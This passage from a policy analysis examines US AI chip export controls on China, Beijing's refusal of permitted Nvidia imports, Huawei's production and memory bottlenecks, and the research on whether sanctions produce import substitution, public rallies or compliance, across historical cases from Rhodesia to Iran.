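| Date | American decision | Chinese decision |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Requires a licence for the H20, which stops sales | |
| July–September 2025 | Allows the H20 again, in return for 15% of the revenue | Questions Nvidia about security and discourages purchases |
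| November 2025 | | Bars foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres |
| December 2025–January 2026 | Allows the much stronger H200, in return for 25% of the revenue | Blocks the H200 at customs |
| July–August 2026 | | Approves limited purchases of the H200 |
| November 2026 | Restricts remote access to American chips | Continues to withhold approval for large-scale imports |

On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) filed a rule against remote access, which means renting chips in a data centre abroad. The rule took effect three days later. According to BIS (2026), it is meant to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. Exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides a "significant" amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China.

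Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is equivalent to

12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips, so the rule allows small Chinese customers but not frontier training. Data centres already above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence. Exporters also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because the bureau fears that traders will divert them to China. Many American-owned buyers in those countries are exempt.

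### Beijing's guidance against Nvidia

Chinese officials had nudged companies towards domestic chips before 2025, but they pressed harder once the H20 came back on sale. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over possible "backdoors" in the chip, and Nvidia denied there were any. In August officials urged companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work. The Financial Times reported in September that the regulator had told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to stop testing and ordering another chip Nvidia had made for China. In November, according to Reuters, the government told state-funded data centres that were less than 30% complete to remove any installed foreign AI chips.

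The H200 was harder to turn down than the H20 because it has more than six times the computing power. Customs officials blocked it in January 2026, but in July the government told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy some. The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026) reports that each company had to state how many it wanted and why, and that the total might be below 200,000. The companies had requested more than twice that number, according to Zafar's *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban* (2026). ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries in August. James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026) adds that each company's American licence allowed up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland.

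By early November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld approval to import them, according to unnamed sources in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, announced that the company had stopped shipping the chips to China (AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026)). She did not explain why, so Beijing's policy may not be the only reason.

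### Why refusing permitted imports is strong evidence

Rising sales of Chinese chips are weak evidence of a substitution policy. If Washington blocks the better product, buyers will take the next best one whatever their government wants. Sales would also have risen in an AI boom even without controls.

Refusing chips that are on offer is stronger evidence because it gives up computing power that a government trying only to relieve a shortage would have accepted. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, for the research group Epoch AI, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei, China's largest maker of AI chips, will produce 1.5 million of them in 2026, and that its current flagship has about half the computing power of an H100. If all 1.5 million were of that type, they would match about 750,000 H100s. An H200 has about the same computing power as an H100, so the H200s waiting in Hong Kong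 were equivalent to roughly 80% of Huawei's estimated output for the year.

Beijing seems to have accepted a worse chip shortage to keep a market for Chinese chipmakers. Requiring most of the H200s to stay abroad also fits this policy, since companies could train models on them there without displacing Huawei at home. As with Russian cheese and Iranian refrigerators, the target's own government provided much of the protection from foreign competition.

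Chinese officials may have had other motives. They may really have feared backdoors, though this fits poorly with letting leading AI companies buy any H200s. They may have wanted a bargaining chip in trade talks. Pride may also have mattered. The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said in July 2025 that the aim of selling the H20 was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology, and the Financial Times reported that senior Chinese officials found his remarks insulting.

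The refusal shows what Beijing wanted, but not whether Chinese chipmakers could deliver it or whether American controls were the reason.

### China's share of its own market

The research firm IDC counted AI accelerators shipped in China in the first half of 2026. TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) gives these results:

| Supplier | Chips shipped | Market share |
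|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 678,000 | 34% |
| Huawei | 572,000 | 28% |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | not given | 7% |
| Cambricon | not given | 5% |
| Kunlunxin | not given | 4% |
| Hygon | not given | 3% |

The five named Chinese suppliers together had 47% of the market, and Li (2026, *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*) puts the total Chinese share above half. Nvidia's shipments fell 44% from a year earlier, while Huawei's rose from just over 300,000.

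Other figures are more favourable to Huawei. ABC News reports that the brokerage Bernstein predicted Nvidia's share would fall to about 8% for all of 2026 and Huawei's would grow to about 50%. Huawei's Eric Xu said in September that its Ascend chips already outsold Nvidia's in China (ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026)). The figures may differ partly because some count revenue instead of chips, or cover different months. But Bernstein's figures are a forecast and Xu was talking about his own company, so IDC's count of shipments is the best guide to the first half of the year.

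The number of chips is a poor measure of computing power because it counts an H20 the same as a chip six times as powerful.

### Output and quality

Somala and Bye compare Huawei's and Nvidia's worldwide output of computing power by multiplying the number of chips each makes by the chips' performance. Nvidia will make about 6 million chips in 2026, four times as many as Huawei, and its B300 is roughly seven times as powerful as Huawei's Ascend 950. Nvidia will therefore produce about 25 times as much computing power as Huawei. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to remain around four years behind until 2030.

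Some industry analysts consider the Ascend 950 roughly comparable to the H200, which seems inconsistent with the estimate that it has half the performance of an H100. The comparison depends partly on the task, because Huawei designed its newer chips to work with shorter, less precise numbers, and they score better in tests that use such numbers. But Huawei's older 910C, which contains two pieces of silicon, is stronger than the 950 on Epoch AI's measure. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* treats this decline as a possible sign of manufacturing problems.

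Many Huawei chips counted as Chinese in the market data have also contained dies made outside China. Dies are the pieces of silicon that carry the circuits, and making them is the hardest part of the work. The consultancy SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that Huawei had obtained more than 2.9 million dies from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC by getting around export controls. According to The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage*, Huawei used these dies for much of its output in 2024 and 2025.

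SemiAnalysis expected the stock to run out within nine months. If it did, Huawei's growth in 2026 must have depended mostly on dies from SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, which would be real import substitution on a large scale.

Memory is now the tightest limit on China's AI chip production. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked memory chips that supply data fast enough for them to run efficiently, and the United States restricted sales of it to China in December 2024. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's output will be less than 4% of Nvidia's in 2026, even with stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory and slower substitutes. With Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, that share could stay around 1% through 2028.

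Chinese memory makers are expanding quickly. CXMT, the largest, reported revenue of 118.7 billion yuan ($17.8 billion) for the third quarter of 2026, seven times as much as a year earlier. The state newspaper Global Times presents this as progress towards self-sufficiency (Zhang (2026), in *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings*). But CXMT attributed part of the increase to higher prices during a memory shortage, and its revenue figure does not show how much high-bandwidth memory it made.

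### Manufacturing equipment

SMIC cannot pack transistors as densely as TSMC because it lacks the most advanced lithography machines, which use light to print circuits on silicon. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier, and the Dutch government has never let it sell them to China. Somala and Bye think China is unlikely to produce its own machines until after 2030. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team had built a prototype that could generate the necessary light but had not yet made a working chip.

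SMIC can still make fairly advanced chips with older machines by printing each layer in several steps, but this takes longer and causes more defects. The added cost is hard to see in sales figures, especially when the state is willing to pay it.

In December 2025, Reuters reported that China was requiring chipmakers adding capacity to buy at least half of their equipment from Chinese suppliers. Much of the less advanced foreign equipment that this excludes was still legal to sell to China, so the requirement is further evidence that Beijing is deliberately replacing even imports it can still buy.

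### Training on Chinese chips

Chinese developers have trained some capable models without Nvidia chips. Huawei used thousands of its own chips to train a large language model in its Pangu series in 2025. In January 2026, the AI company Zhipu said it had trained GLM-Image, an image generator, entirely on Huawei hardware.

Frontier training has been harder to shift to Chinese chips. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a new model on Ascend chips at the government's urging, run into repeated technical failures and gone back to Nvidia for training, while keeping Ascend chips for running the model. Nearly a year later, Li still described Nvidia as dominant in frontier training, even though Chinese suppliers held more than half the market.

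Software is a large part of the reason. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the programming tools for Chinese chips as unstable, poorly documented and full of bugs. A training run can involve thousands of chips working together for weeks, so an occasional fault that would barely matter to a chatbot user can halt the whole run. Epoch AI expects that for at least the next few years, Chinese developers will still prefer to train on Western chips but will use Chinese ones at extra cost when they have to.

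### How short of computing power China remains

Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is probably one of the largest AI data centres in China. Cottier and Bye estimated its capacity from satellite images in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026). They counted the cooling units on the buildings to work out how much electricity the computers could use. They then used Huawei's sales over time to estimate which chips would fill the buildings, assuming a chip enters service four months after its sale.

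The result was about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones, equivalent to 81,000 H100s. Horinger therefore has about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2, the SpaceX site in Tennessee that Epoch AI ranks as the world's largest. The 90% range is wide, from 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, or about 3% to 12% of Colossus 2. Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger, and expect Horinger to remain far behind Colossus 2 until at least 2028.

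Comparing the largest sites does not show how much computing power each country's developers can use, because Chinese companies spread their chips over many locations and rent a great deal of capacity abroad. ServerNews, a Russian trade site, cites estimates from the South China Morning Post that this rented capacity is equivalent to about 1 million H100s in 2026 and would reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure is larger than Huawei's output for the year. The forecast predates the remote-access rule by three weeks, so it is now probably too high unless companies obtain licences or evade the rule.

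Chinese developers have said they are short of computing power. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. In its technical report on the V3.2 model, published in December 2025, DeepSeek attributed the model's narrower world knowledge to less training computation. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then head of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving existing customers took up most of his team's computing power, while American rivals could devote far more to research.

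Developers may exaggerate a shortage to excuse weaker models or to win permission to import. But their requests to buy more than 400,000 H200s, made while Beijing was openly urging them to buy Chinese chips, are stronger evidence of one. Analysts quoted in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) saw the July approvals as temporary relief from a training bottleneck, with self-sufficiency still the goal. Huawei has shelved plans to sell AI chips overseas because it cannot meet demand at home (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*).

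### Did the controls cause the substitution?

Those who think the controls backfired point out that Chinese companies had little reason to support the state's push for self-reliance when they could buy better chips abroad. The Made in China 2025 plan called for the country to make 40% of its chips by 2020 and 70% by 2025, but the research firm IC Insights put the actual share in 2020 at about 16%. In *China's Sputnik Moment?* (2021), the technology analyst Dan Wang argued that earlier American restrictions had given China's leading private companies their own interest in domestic suppliers.

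If he is right, the controls gave Chinese chipmakers large customers with a reason to help them improve, which subsidies could not provide. The 2007 export rule seems to have helped Chinese suppliers in the same way.

The opposing argument is that China was going to build its own chips anyway. In 2014, eight years before the AI chip controls, the government adopted a national plan for the industry and set up an investment fund that raised about 139 billion yuan. On this view, the controls at most changed the programme's speed, and they still deny China the things it finds hardest to make. CFR argues that Huawei is falling further behind Nvidia because of the controls. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* argues more cautiously that controls can slow and disrupt Chinese efforts but cannot stop them.

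Both sides could be largely right. Beijing may have wanted self-reliance since 2014, the controls may have persuaded companies to cooperate, and the resulting chips may still be much worse than Nvidia's. The two sides actually disagree about whether companies changed their behaviour because Washington might cut them off or because Beijing told them what to buy.

Purchases give more support to the second explanation. IDC's figures imply that Nvidia shipped about 1.2 million accelerators in China in the first half of 2025, roughly four times as many as Huawei. More than two years after the first AI chip controls, Chinese companies were still buying whatever Washington let Nvidia sell. Nvidia's share dropped after the American ban on the H20 and Beijing's campaign against the chip, which came within a few months of each other. China Money Network's *Huawei Gains Ground in China’s AI Chip Market,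 Nvidia’s Share Falls* (2026) cites both American restrictions and Beijing's promotion of Chinese chips as reasons for Nvidia's difficulties.

However, a company can buy every Nvidia chip it can get and still help Huawei as insurance. Sales figures would miss that kind of cooperation until the Chinese chips were good enough to use. Better evidence could come from three places:

- **Company records.** Contracts and engineering work with Chinese chipmakers between October 2022 and mid-2025 would show whether cooperation grew before Beijing's campaign began. The earlier restrictions on Huawei complicate this test, since some companies may already have changed course in 2019 or 2020.
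- **Chips that Washington does not restrict.** The 2014 plan also covered ordinary chips. If China's share grew much faster in restricted types than in unrestricted ones with similar subsidies, the controls probably made a difference. But subsidies may have followed the controls, which would make similar comparisons hard to find.
- **A period of open trade.** If both governments let the H200 in freely and companies went on ordering large numbers of weaker Chinese chips, that would suggest a lasting change in what they wanted. Beijing's refusal has so far prevented this test.

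Even if the controls caused Chinese chipmaking to grow, they did not necessarily backfire. Epoch AI compares Huawei with Nvidia, but testing for backfire requires comparing China today with how it would have fared without controls. Without them, China would probably have bought millions of Nvidia's best chips, which would have given it far more computing power than it has now but made it more dependent on American suppliers. The controls have probably reduced China's current capability while making it better able to withstand the next cut-off, and the second effect may grow with time.

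### What Chinese survey experiments measure

Beijing's refusal of American chips is weak evidence of public opinion, since officials decide which chips may enter the country. Survey experiments can test whether American pressure makes ordinary Chinese people more hostile to economic ties. David Steinberg and Yeling Tan tested this during the trade war that began in 2018, and report in *Public Responses to Foreign Protectionism* (2023) that telling Chinese respondents about American protectionism reduced their support for trade.

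This resembles what Frye found in Russia, where a reminder of sanctions lowered people's opinion of the United States without measurably raising support for their own leaders. Someone may want to answer tariffs with tariffs out of fairness and have no view on AI chips. Questions about technology cooperation call for the same caution, since a person who no longer wants joint research with Americans might prefer to work with Europeans, or might want less money spent on technology.

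In another design, researchers remind people of American technology sanctions and then ask how willing they are to share data. This measure is more relevant to AI because developers need data to train models. But even a large increase in willingness could reflect trust in the organisation collecting the data, or a wish to appear patriotic to the pollster.

Neither type of experiment measures support for a national AI programme. To measure it, researchers would need to describe such a programme and its costs, such as higher taxes or less money for health care, and tell only some respondents about the chip controls. They would also need a group told about American hostility in general, but not about the controls, to separate the effect of the controls from the effect of the wider rivalry.

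## Conditions that separate backfire from compliance

In Russia, Iran and China, domestic producers gained most when their own government kept foreign competitors out. This protection helps explain import substitution, but it explains little about whether the public will rally or the government will eventually concede. The table compares the cases on eight conditions that might explain these outcomes. "Stake" means what the leaders would risk by conceding, and "relief" means the sender's promise to lift the sanctions if they did. The entries are rough judgements because nobody has measured most of these conditions consistently across countries.

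| Case | Stake for leaders | Skill in the denied goods | Home market | Other suppliers | Expected duration | Credible relief | State help for losers | Control of information | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rhodesia, 1965–79 | Very high | Good for simple goods, none for oil | Small | Many, through South Africa | Uncertain | Fairly high | Strong for whites | Partial | Much substitution, then decline; rally possible; complied during a war |
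| South Africa, 1963–94 | Very high | Good for fuel and basic arms | Medium | Some for oil, few for credit | Long | Fairly high | Strong for whites | Partial | Costly substitution; rally unclear; complied, for several reasons |
| Russia, 2014–21 | High | Good for food, poor for machinery | Large | Many | Uncertain | Doubtful | Strong for sanctioned firms | Strong | Substitution in food; small rally at most; kept Crimea |
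| Russia since 2022 | Very high | Poor for chips and airliners | Large | China and resellers | Long | Low | Weak for importers | Very strong | Limited substitution; rally mostly due to the war; no compliance |
| Iran, 2012–15 | Moderate | Moderate | Medium | Some | Uncertain | Moderate | Partial | Strong | Little substitution; rally unclear; largely complied |
| Iran since 2018 | High | Fair for appliances, poor for vehicles | Medium | Some, mainly for parts | Long | Very low | Mainly for loyal groups | Strong | Substitution in appliances; mixed signs of a rally; no compliance |
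| China, 2007 rule | No demand | Moderate | Very large | Few in practice | Open-ended | None offered | Little known | Strong | More patents; rally not measured; nothing to comply with |
| China, Entity List | Usually no demand | High at leading firms | Very large | Mainly Chinese | Open-ended | Low | Subsidies | Strong | Named firms shrank, suppliers gained; rally not measured |
| China, AI chips since 2022 | No demand | Growing, weak in memory and lithography | Very large | Few, plus rented chips abroad | Long | Not tied to a concession | Strong for chipmakers | Strong | Much substitution with weaker chips; rally not measured |

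Nine cases are too few to separate the effects of eight conditions, especially when several conditions change together. Iran comes closest to a controlled comparison because it made a deal in 2015 and refused one after 2018 under the same political system and Supreme Leader. The promise of sanctions relief was much less believable the second time, which may explain the refusal, but American demands had also grown. Research on other countries helps show which conditions matter.

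### Know-how, market size and time

The best evidence that import substitution depends on existing know-how comes from comparisons within one country, where the leaders, the market and the politics are the same. Russia replaced imported pork much more easily than imported machinery, though it had banned Western pork but not Western machinery. Among Chinese firms on the Entity List, those in industries closer to the technological frontier lost fewer patents.

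The Soviet Union is a useful test of the other conditions because it had both the scale and the time to develop substitutes. Its economy was very large, and Western controls on technology exports to it lasted for more than four decades. It also stole and smuggled in a great deal of Western equipment. But according to *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a study of Cold War export controls and their lessons for China, Soviet industry struggled to absorb what it acquired. At one chemical plant, the managers made British exporters rewrite the instruction "open valve A" to specify using both hands and making three anticlockwise turns. By the time engineers had copied a Western plant, Western technology had advanced.

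According to the study, incentives were more to blame than education. Soviet scientists were among the best in the world, but factory managers gained little by risking a new process, and the armed forces had priority for money and talent. Little military technology spread to civilian industry. A large market therefore seems to help only if many firms compete to serve it, as they do in China. Rhodesia's manufacturers expanded quickly despite a tiny market because the goods were simple and the factories already existed.

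How long sanctions are expected to last matters mainly to investors whose projects take years to pay back, such as Russia's cattle farmers under the food ban. But Soviet planners had good reason to expect lasting controls and still failed to catch up, so a long embargo motivates a country to build substitutes but doesn't give it the ability to do so.

### Other suppliers and the breadth of the coalition

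A sender can limit a target's ability to switch suppliers by persuading other producers to join the sanctions. The longest attempt was CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls. From 1949 to 1994 the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan used it to withhold computers, telecommunications equipment, machine tools and other goods from the Soviet bloc. Its members met in Paris to agree on lists of banned technology, but no treaty bound them.

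CoCom probably slowed the Soviet Union down, though nobody knows by how much. In 1978 the official in charge of export controls at the US Defense Department estimated that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of about two to five years. The department later calculated that Soviet theft and smuggling had cut the lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years a decade later. The two estimates of the lead in the 1970s are hard to reconcile, and both came from a department that wanted strict controls. Even without an embargo, Soviet inefficiency would have left a gap.

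Even this broad coalition leaked. Members could ask for exceptions, and the number of exceptions rose into the thousands a year during the détente of the 1970s. One of them let an American company sell the Soviet Union grinding machines for precision ball bearings, which probably helped it improve its missile guidance. In the 1980s investigators found that Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway had sold the Soviet Union advanced milling machines, which it used to make quieter submarine propellers. Toshiba had turned down earlier Soviet requests but changed its mind after learning that French firms were selling similar equipment. Once one member sells, the others lose business by refusing to sell, and their refusal no longer deprives the target of much.

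The coalition worked best in the 1960s, when it had agreed on a short list of militarily important goods. The list tended to grow after crises. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, the United States pressed its partners to restrict personal computers, including those in common commercial use. A longer list blocks more of the allies' trade and gives customs officers more to check, so a sender may have to choose between controlling many goods and keeping many partners.

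*Hard Then, Harder Now* predicts that controls on China will weaken faster than those on the Soviet Union did, because China trades far more with American allies and its firms are better at absorbing technology. Its example is Huawei, which developed its own operating system after losing American suppliers and came back "arguably stronger". Huawei is stronger in the sense that it is more independent, but it still produces only a small fraction as much AI computing power as Nvidia.

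A sanctions coalition that includes every supplier country leaves buyers in the target country with no foreign source. This does more damage at first, but it also gives local producers their best opportunity to replace imports. Whether they can use it depends on their know-how.

### When people rally

Israel shows that a rally can happen without serious economic loss or a controlled press. In November 2015 the European Commission called on EU countries to label food and cosmetics from Israeli settlements in the West Bank and other occupied territory. *The EU Decision to Indicate the Origin of Products from the Settlements* (Eran, Feldman and Yashiv, 2015) put the affected exports at about $50 million a year, a trivial sum for Israel. Yet *How Sanctions Affect Public Opinion in Target Countries* (Grossman, Manekin and Margalit, 2018) found that the decision increased hostility towards Europe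 and support for hardline policies.

They then ran a survey experiment that varied the type of sanction and the country or group imposing it. Israelis became more willing to make concessions only when the survey described a comprehensive boycott by a key strategic ally, a scenario the researchers considered very unlikely. Respondents had only read about the boycott, and living through one could make them more willing to compromise or angrier.

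Economic loss seems to have moved opinion in Ukraine away from what Russia would have wanted. During a dispute with Ukraine, Russia cut gas exports and the price of gas rose sharply, which hit people connected to a centralised gas and heating system hardest. *Sanctions and Public Opinion* (Seitz and Zazzaro, 2019) compares people's political and economic views before and after the dispute. Those connected to the centralised system were significantly more likely than others to move towards the Western-style political and economic system that Ukraine's government preferred.

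This is a kind of rally, but a shift towards markets and democracy is not the same as approval of a leader. Centralised heating is also more common in towns, where opinion may have been becoming more pro-Western for other reasons. If the result is sound, it contrasts with Frye's surveys in Russia, where reminders of sanctions reduced support among people in financial trouble, possibly because Ukrainians could see who had raised the price of their gas, while Russians could blame their slow economy on sanctions, the oil price or their own government.

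The way a sender presents its sanctions also affects how people respond to them. Sejersen (2019), in *Severing the lifelines of tyranny*, summarises a survey experiment in Venezuela, where the United States had imposed sanctions on members of Nicolás Maduro's government. Moderates and opposition supporters were more likely to support sanctions on named individuals than conventional sanctions. According to Blauberger, Makaradze and Spilker's *In defense of international sanctions*, the published version also found that Venezuelans saw sanctions as more legitimate when the United States justified them as a defence of human rights, and were more likely to rally behind the government when it called Venezuela a threat.

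Moderates and opposition supporters are the easiest to persuade, though, and approving of sanctions does not necessarily make them more willing to confront the government. The economic damage in Venezuela may even have driven out some of the people the sanctions were supposed to help. Idrobo used employment records to show that the economic collapse was worse where the opposition had been strong in 2013, probably because the regime did not protect its opponents from the sanctions and more of them emigrated. Turnout then fell most in those places, so sanctions can make a government safer without increasing its support.

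### Control of information

Biersteker and van Bergeijk expect a rally to be more likely when the government controls the media, but the Israeli backlash shows that such control isn't necessary. Two experiments help explain why.

Liou (2024), in *Three Essays on the Initiation and Consequences of Economic Sanctions*, showed people in India a foreign government's human rights case for sanctions together with their own government's reply. Their support for human rights and sympathy for protesters fell. The reply seems to have been more persuasive, largely because people came to see the sanctioning country as a threat.

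Blauberger and colleagues tested whether someone other than the government could change this. In March 2023 they showed 2,000 people each in Hungary and Poland descriptions of EU sanctions. They varied six features independently and at random, including who supported the sanctions and how the EU justified them, to estimate how much each one changed people's approval. Fair procedures, a justification based on the rule of law and support from the domestic opposition all made the sanctions more acceptable.

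Opposition parties may rarely give that support, because the government can then call them traitors. They can also give it only where they are free to speak. If so, control of information matters more because it silences people in the country who could answer the government's message than because it spreads that message, which people may believe anyway.

Street rallies are another possible sign of public support, and Hellmeier studies them in *How Foreign Pressure Affects Mass Mobilization in Favor of Authoritarian Regimes* (2021). But rallies are difficult to interpret. Hellmeier and Weidmann argue in *Pulling the Strings?* (2020) that autocrats mobilise their supporters strategically. A large crowd after new sanctions may therefore reflect the government's ability to organise a rally as much as any change of opinion.

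### Whether sanctions weaken leaders

Public opinion in the sanctioned country matters to the sender only if it threatens the leader's position. In *Do Economic Sanctions Destabilize Country Leaders?*, Marinov (2005) found, in data from many countries and years, that leaders under economic pressure were more likely to lose power. He also argues that sanctions can coerce a leader only if they have this effect, because a leader whose hold on power is unaffected has no reason to give in. If he is right, rallies that make leaders safer must be uncommon.

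Licht (2015), in *Hazards or Hassles*, found much less danger to leaders than earlier work had, and concluded that sanctions rarely destabilise their targets. Governments may choose to threaten and sanction leaders who are already in trouble. For example, if leaders under sanctions have a 15% chance of losing office each year and other leaders have a 10% chance, sanctions appear to add 5 points. But if the sanctioned leaders would have faced a 14% risk anyway, the true effect is 1 point. Licht allowed for such differences and used better data on how leaders lost office. Her result deserves more weight because it deals with the most obvious flaw in the earlier comparison. It doesn't imply that sanctions usually produce rallies, since a leader's chances of survival may not change much.

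The average also combines regimes that respond differently to sanctions. *Dealing with Tyranny* (2010) finds that between 1960 and 1997, sanctions made personalist dictators, who rule through personal loyalty, more likely to lose power, including through coups. Sanctions had little effect on leaders of single-party and military regimes. This fits the idea that personalist dictators need money to reward followers, while parties have other ways to keep their members loyal.

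Governments are also harder to destabilise when they can shield the people they depend on, as those of Rhodesia, South Africa and Russia did. A ruler may even choose to make matters worse for everyone else. *Targeting Autocrats* (Oechslin, 2013) notes that regimes under sanctions tend to adopt policies that greatly increase the damage, and offers a model to explain why. Severe public hardship may therefore be a poor sign that a government is about to give way.

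### The stake and the shadow of later disputes

Governments concede more readily when they can survive doing so. Sejersen describes Clara Portela's study of EU sanctions from 1991 to 2010, which looked for combinations of conditions that led to concessions. The only condition that appeared necessary was that the regime could stay in power after conceding. Uzbekistan's government, for example, released political prisoners and abolished the death penalty. The EU then lifted its sanctions in 2009, and the president remained in office.

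Outsiders can't observe how much a regime values a policy, which weakens this finding. They may conclude that the stake was low just because the regime gave way, which makes the explanation circular. Hufbauer and colleagues' finding that modest demands succeed more often is less open to this objection, because it classifies cases by what the sender asked for.

The stake includes what a concession would cost in later disputes. The political scientist Daniel Drezner developed this argument in *The Sanctions Paradox* (1999). A target that expects further conflict with the sender worries that giving way now will make it look weak, or leave it with fewer resources, the next time. In simplified form, it concedes only if

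S > V + p × L

A target gives way when S, its loss from sanctions, is greater than V + pL, its total loss from conceding. V is the value of the disputed policy, p is the chance of another dispute, and L is how much a concession now would hurt the target in that dispute. Suppose S is 10, V is 6 and L is 10. If the sender is an ally and p is 0.1, the target would lose 7 by conceding, so it gives way. If the sender is a rival and p is 0.6, it would lose 12, so it holds out against the same sanctions and the same demand.

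Similarly, a sender that expects more disputes with the target gains more from a concession, so it will accept higher costs to get one. Governments are therefore most eager to sanction rivals, who are least likely to yield, and most reluctant to sanction allies, who would often give way. This is the paradox in Drezner's title. A sender may also hesitate to weaken a friendly foreign leader's position at home. *Political relations, leader stability, and economic coercion* examines this concern alongside the wish for concessions.

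Several findings fit Drezner's argument. Rhodesia yielded to pressure from South Africa, its closest partner, after resisting Britain for years. The Israelis in the survey experiment would make concessions only to an ally. But researchers can't measure a government's expectations directly, so they use alliances or past conflicts as stand-ins. Allies also usually trade more with each other, so sanctions between them are more costly, which could explain the same pattern.

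The formula may be able to explain Iran's 2015 agreement with the United States, even though a concession to an adversary looks like a counterexample. Iran kept a nuclear programme that it could expand again if the deal collapsed, and it began doing so in 2019. A reversible concession has a low L, whereas permanently giving up a capability has a high L because the country would enter every later dispute without it.

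### Relief and dependence on a patron

A target also has to believe that the sender will lift the sanctions if it concedes. If it expects that conceding won't end them, S doesn't affect its decision. Iran after 2018 is the clearest example, but one case is limited evidence. In comparisons of many cases, the effect of doubts about relief is hard to separate from the effect of the hostility that causes them.

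Having another supplier usually makes it easier for a sanctioned state to resist sanctions, but depending on only one can make it harder. Sejersen studied Belarus, which relied on Russia for economic support. When the West imposed sanctions, Belarus could no longer credibly threaten to leave Russia for the West, so Russia could ask for more in return for its help. Belarus then made selective, visible concessions to the West to recover some bargaining power. A patron can also use the dependence to push the sanctioned state into a settlement, as South Africa did with Rhodesia. China has not so far done this with Russia over Ukraine.

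Sejersen reviews a study that linked the success of United Nations sanctions to narrow goals, financial measures and additional sanctions on a neighbouring country. The last of these suggests that closing an alternative route can matter. But the study counted only five successes in 50 attempts at coercion, so these links could easily be due to chance.

### Ranking the conditions

The table ranks the conditions by the strength of the evidence for them, not by the size of their effect. It also includes two conditions missing from the comparison of cases: the popularity of the disputed policy and the expectation of future disputes.

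| Rank | Condition | Import substitution | Rally | Compliance | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Know-how in the denied goods | More | No clear effect | Delays it at most | Strong |
| 2 | Other suppliers | Less | No clear effect | Less, unless one patron dominates | Strong for trade, moderate for compliance |
| 3 | Popularity of the disputed policy | No clear effect | More | Probably less | Moderate to strong |
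| 4 | High stake for leaders | More effort, uncertain results | No clear effect | Less | Moderate |
| 5 | State help for losers | Can help or waste resources | Uncertain | Probably less | Moderate |
| 6 | Expected future disputes | Probably more | Probably more | Less | Moderate in theory, indirect in data |
| 7 | Credible relief | Less | Unknown | More | Limited, mainly from Iran |
| 8 | Long expected duration | More, if firms have the skills | Unknown | Unclear | Limited |
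| 9 | Control of information | No clear effect | Helps, but not necessary | Probably less | Mixed |
| 10 | Large home market | Probably more | No clear effect | Unclear | Weak |

Know-how comes first because several kinds of evidence support it, including company data from China, product data from Russia and the Soviet failure under CoCom. Customs records are almost as good evidence that buyers turn to other suppliers when they can. For both conditions, researchers can count goods and firms, while much of the evidence on compliance relies on judging why a government acted.

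The popularity of the disputed policy is the best-supported predictor of a rally. Frye traced the Russian rally mainly to Crimea, and the Israeli backlash also concerned territory and national identity. How much people lost is a weaker predictor, since the Israeli backlash occurred even though Israelis lost almost nothing, and hardship seems to have had opposite effects in Ukraine and Russia.

Few conditions predict both import substitution and a rally. A country with skilled engineers could replace lost imports even if the sanctioned policy is too unpopular to raise support for its leaders, and a popular policy could produce a rally in a country that lacks the industry to replace the goods. Expected hostility is the most likely link between the two, because it gives firms a reason to find safer suppliers and the public a reason to support its leaders. Researchers have tested these two effects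 separately, in different countries, but nobody has measured both in response to the same sanctions.

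## What the conditions predict for coercion over frontier AI

American chip controls limit the AI that China can build, but Washington has not offered to lift them if China stops building it. Several published plans for halting or slowing frontier AI would have governments demand that other states stop or slow development, and penalise those that refuse. No government has adopted these plans, so any forecast of their effects has to rely on how similar pressure has worked elsewhere.

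### What outsiders would face

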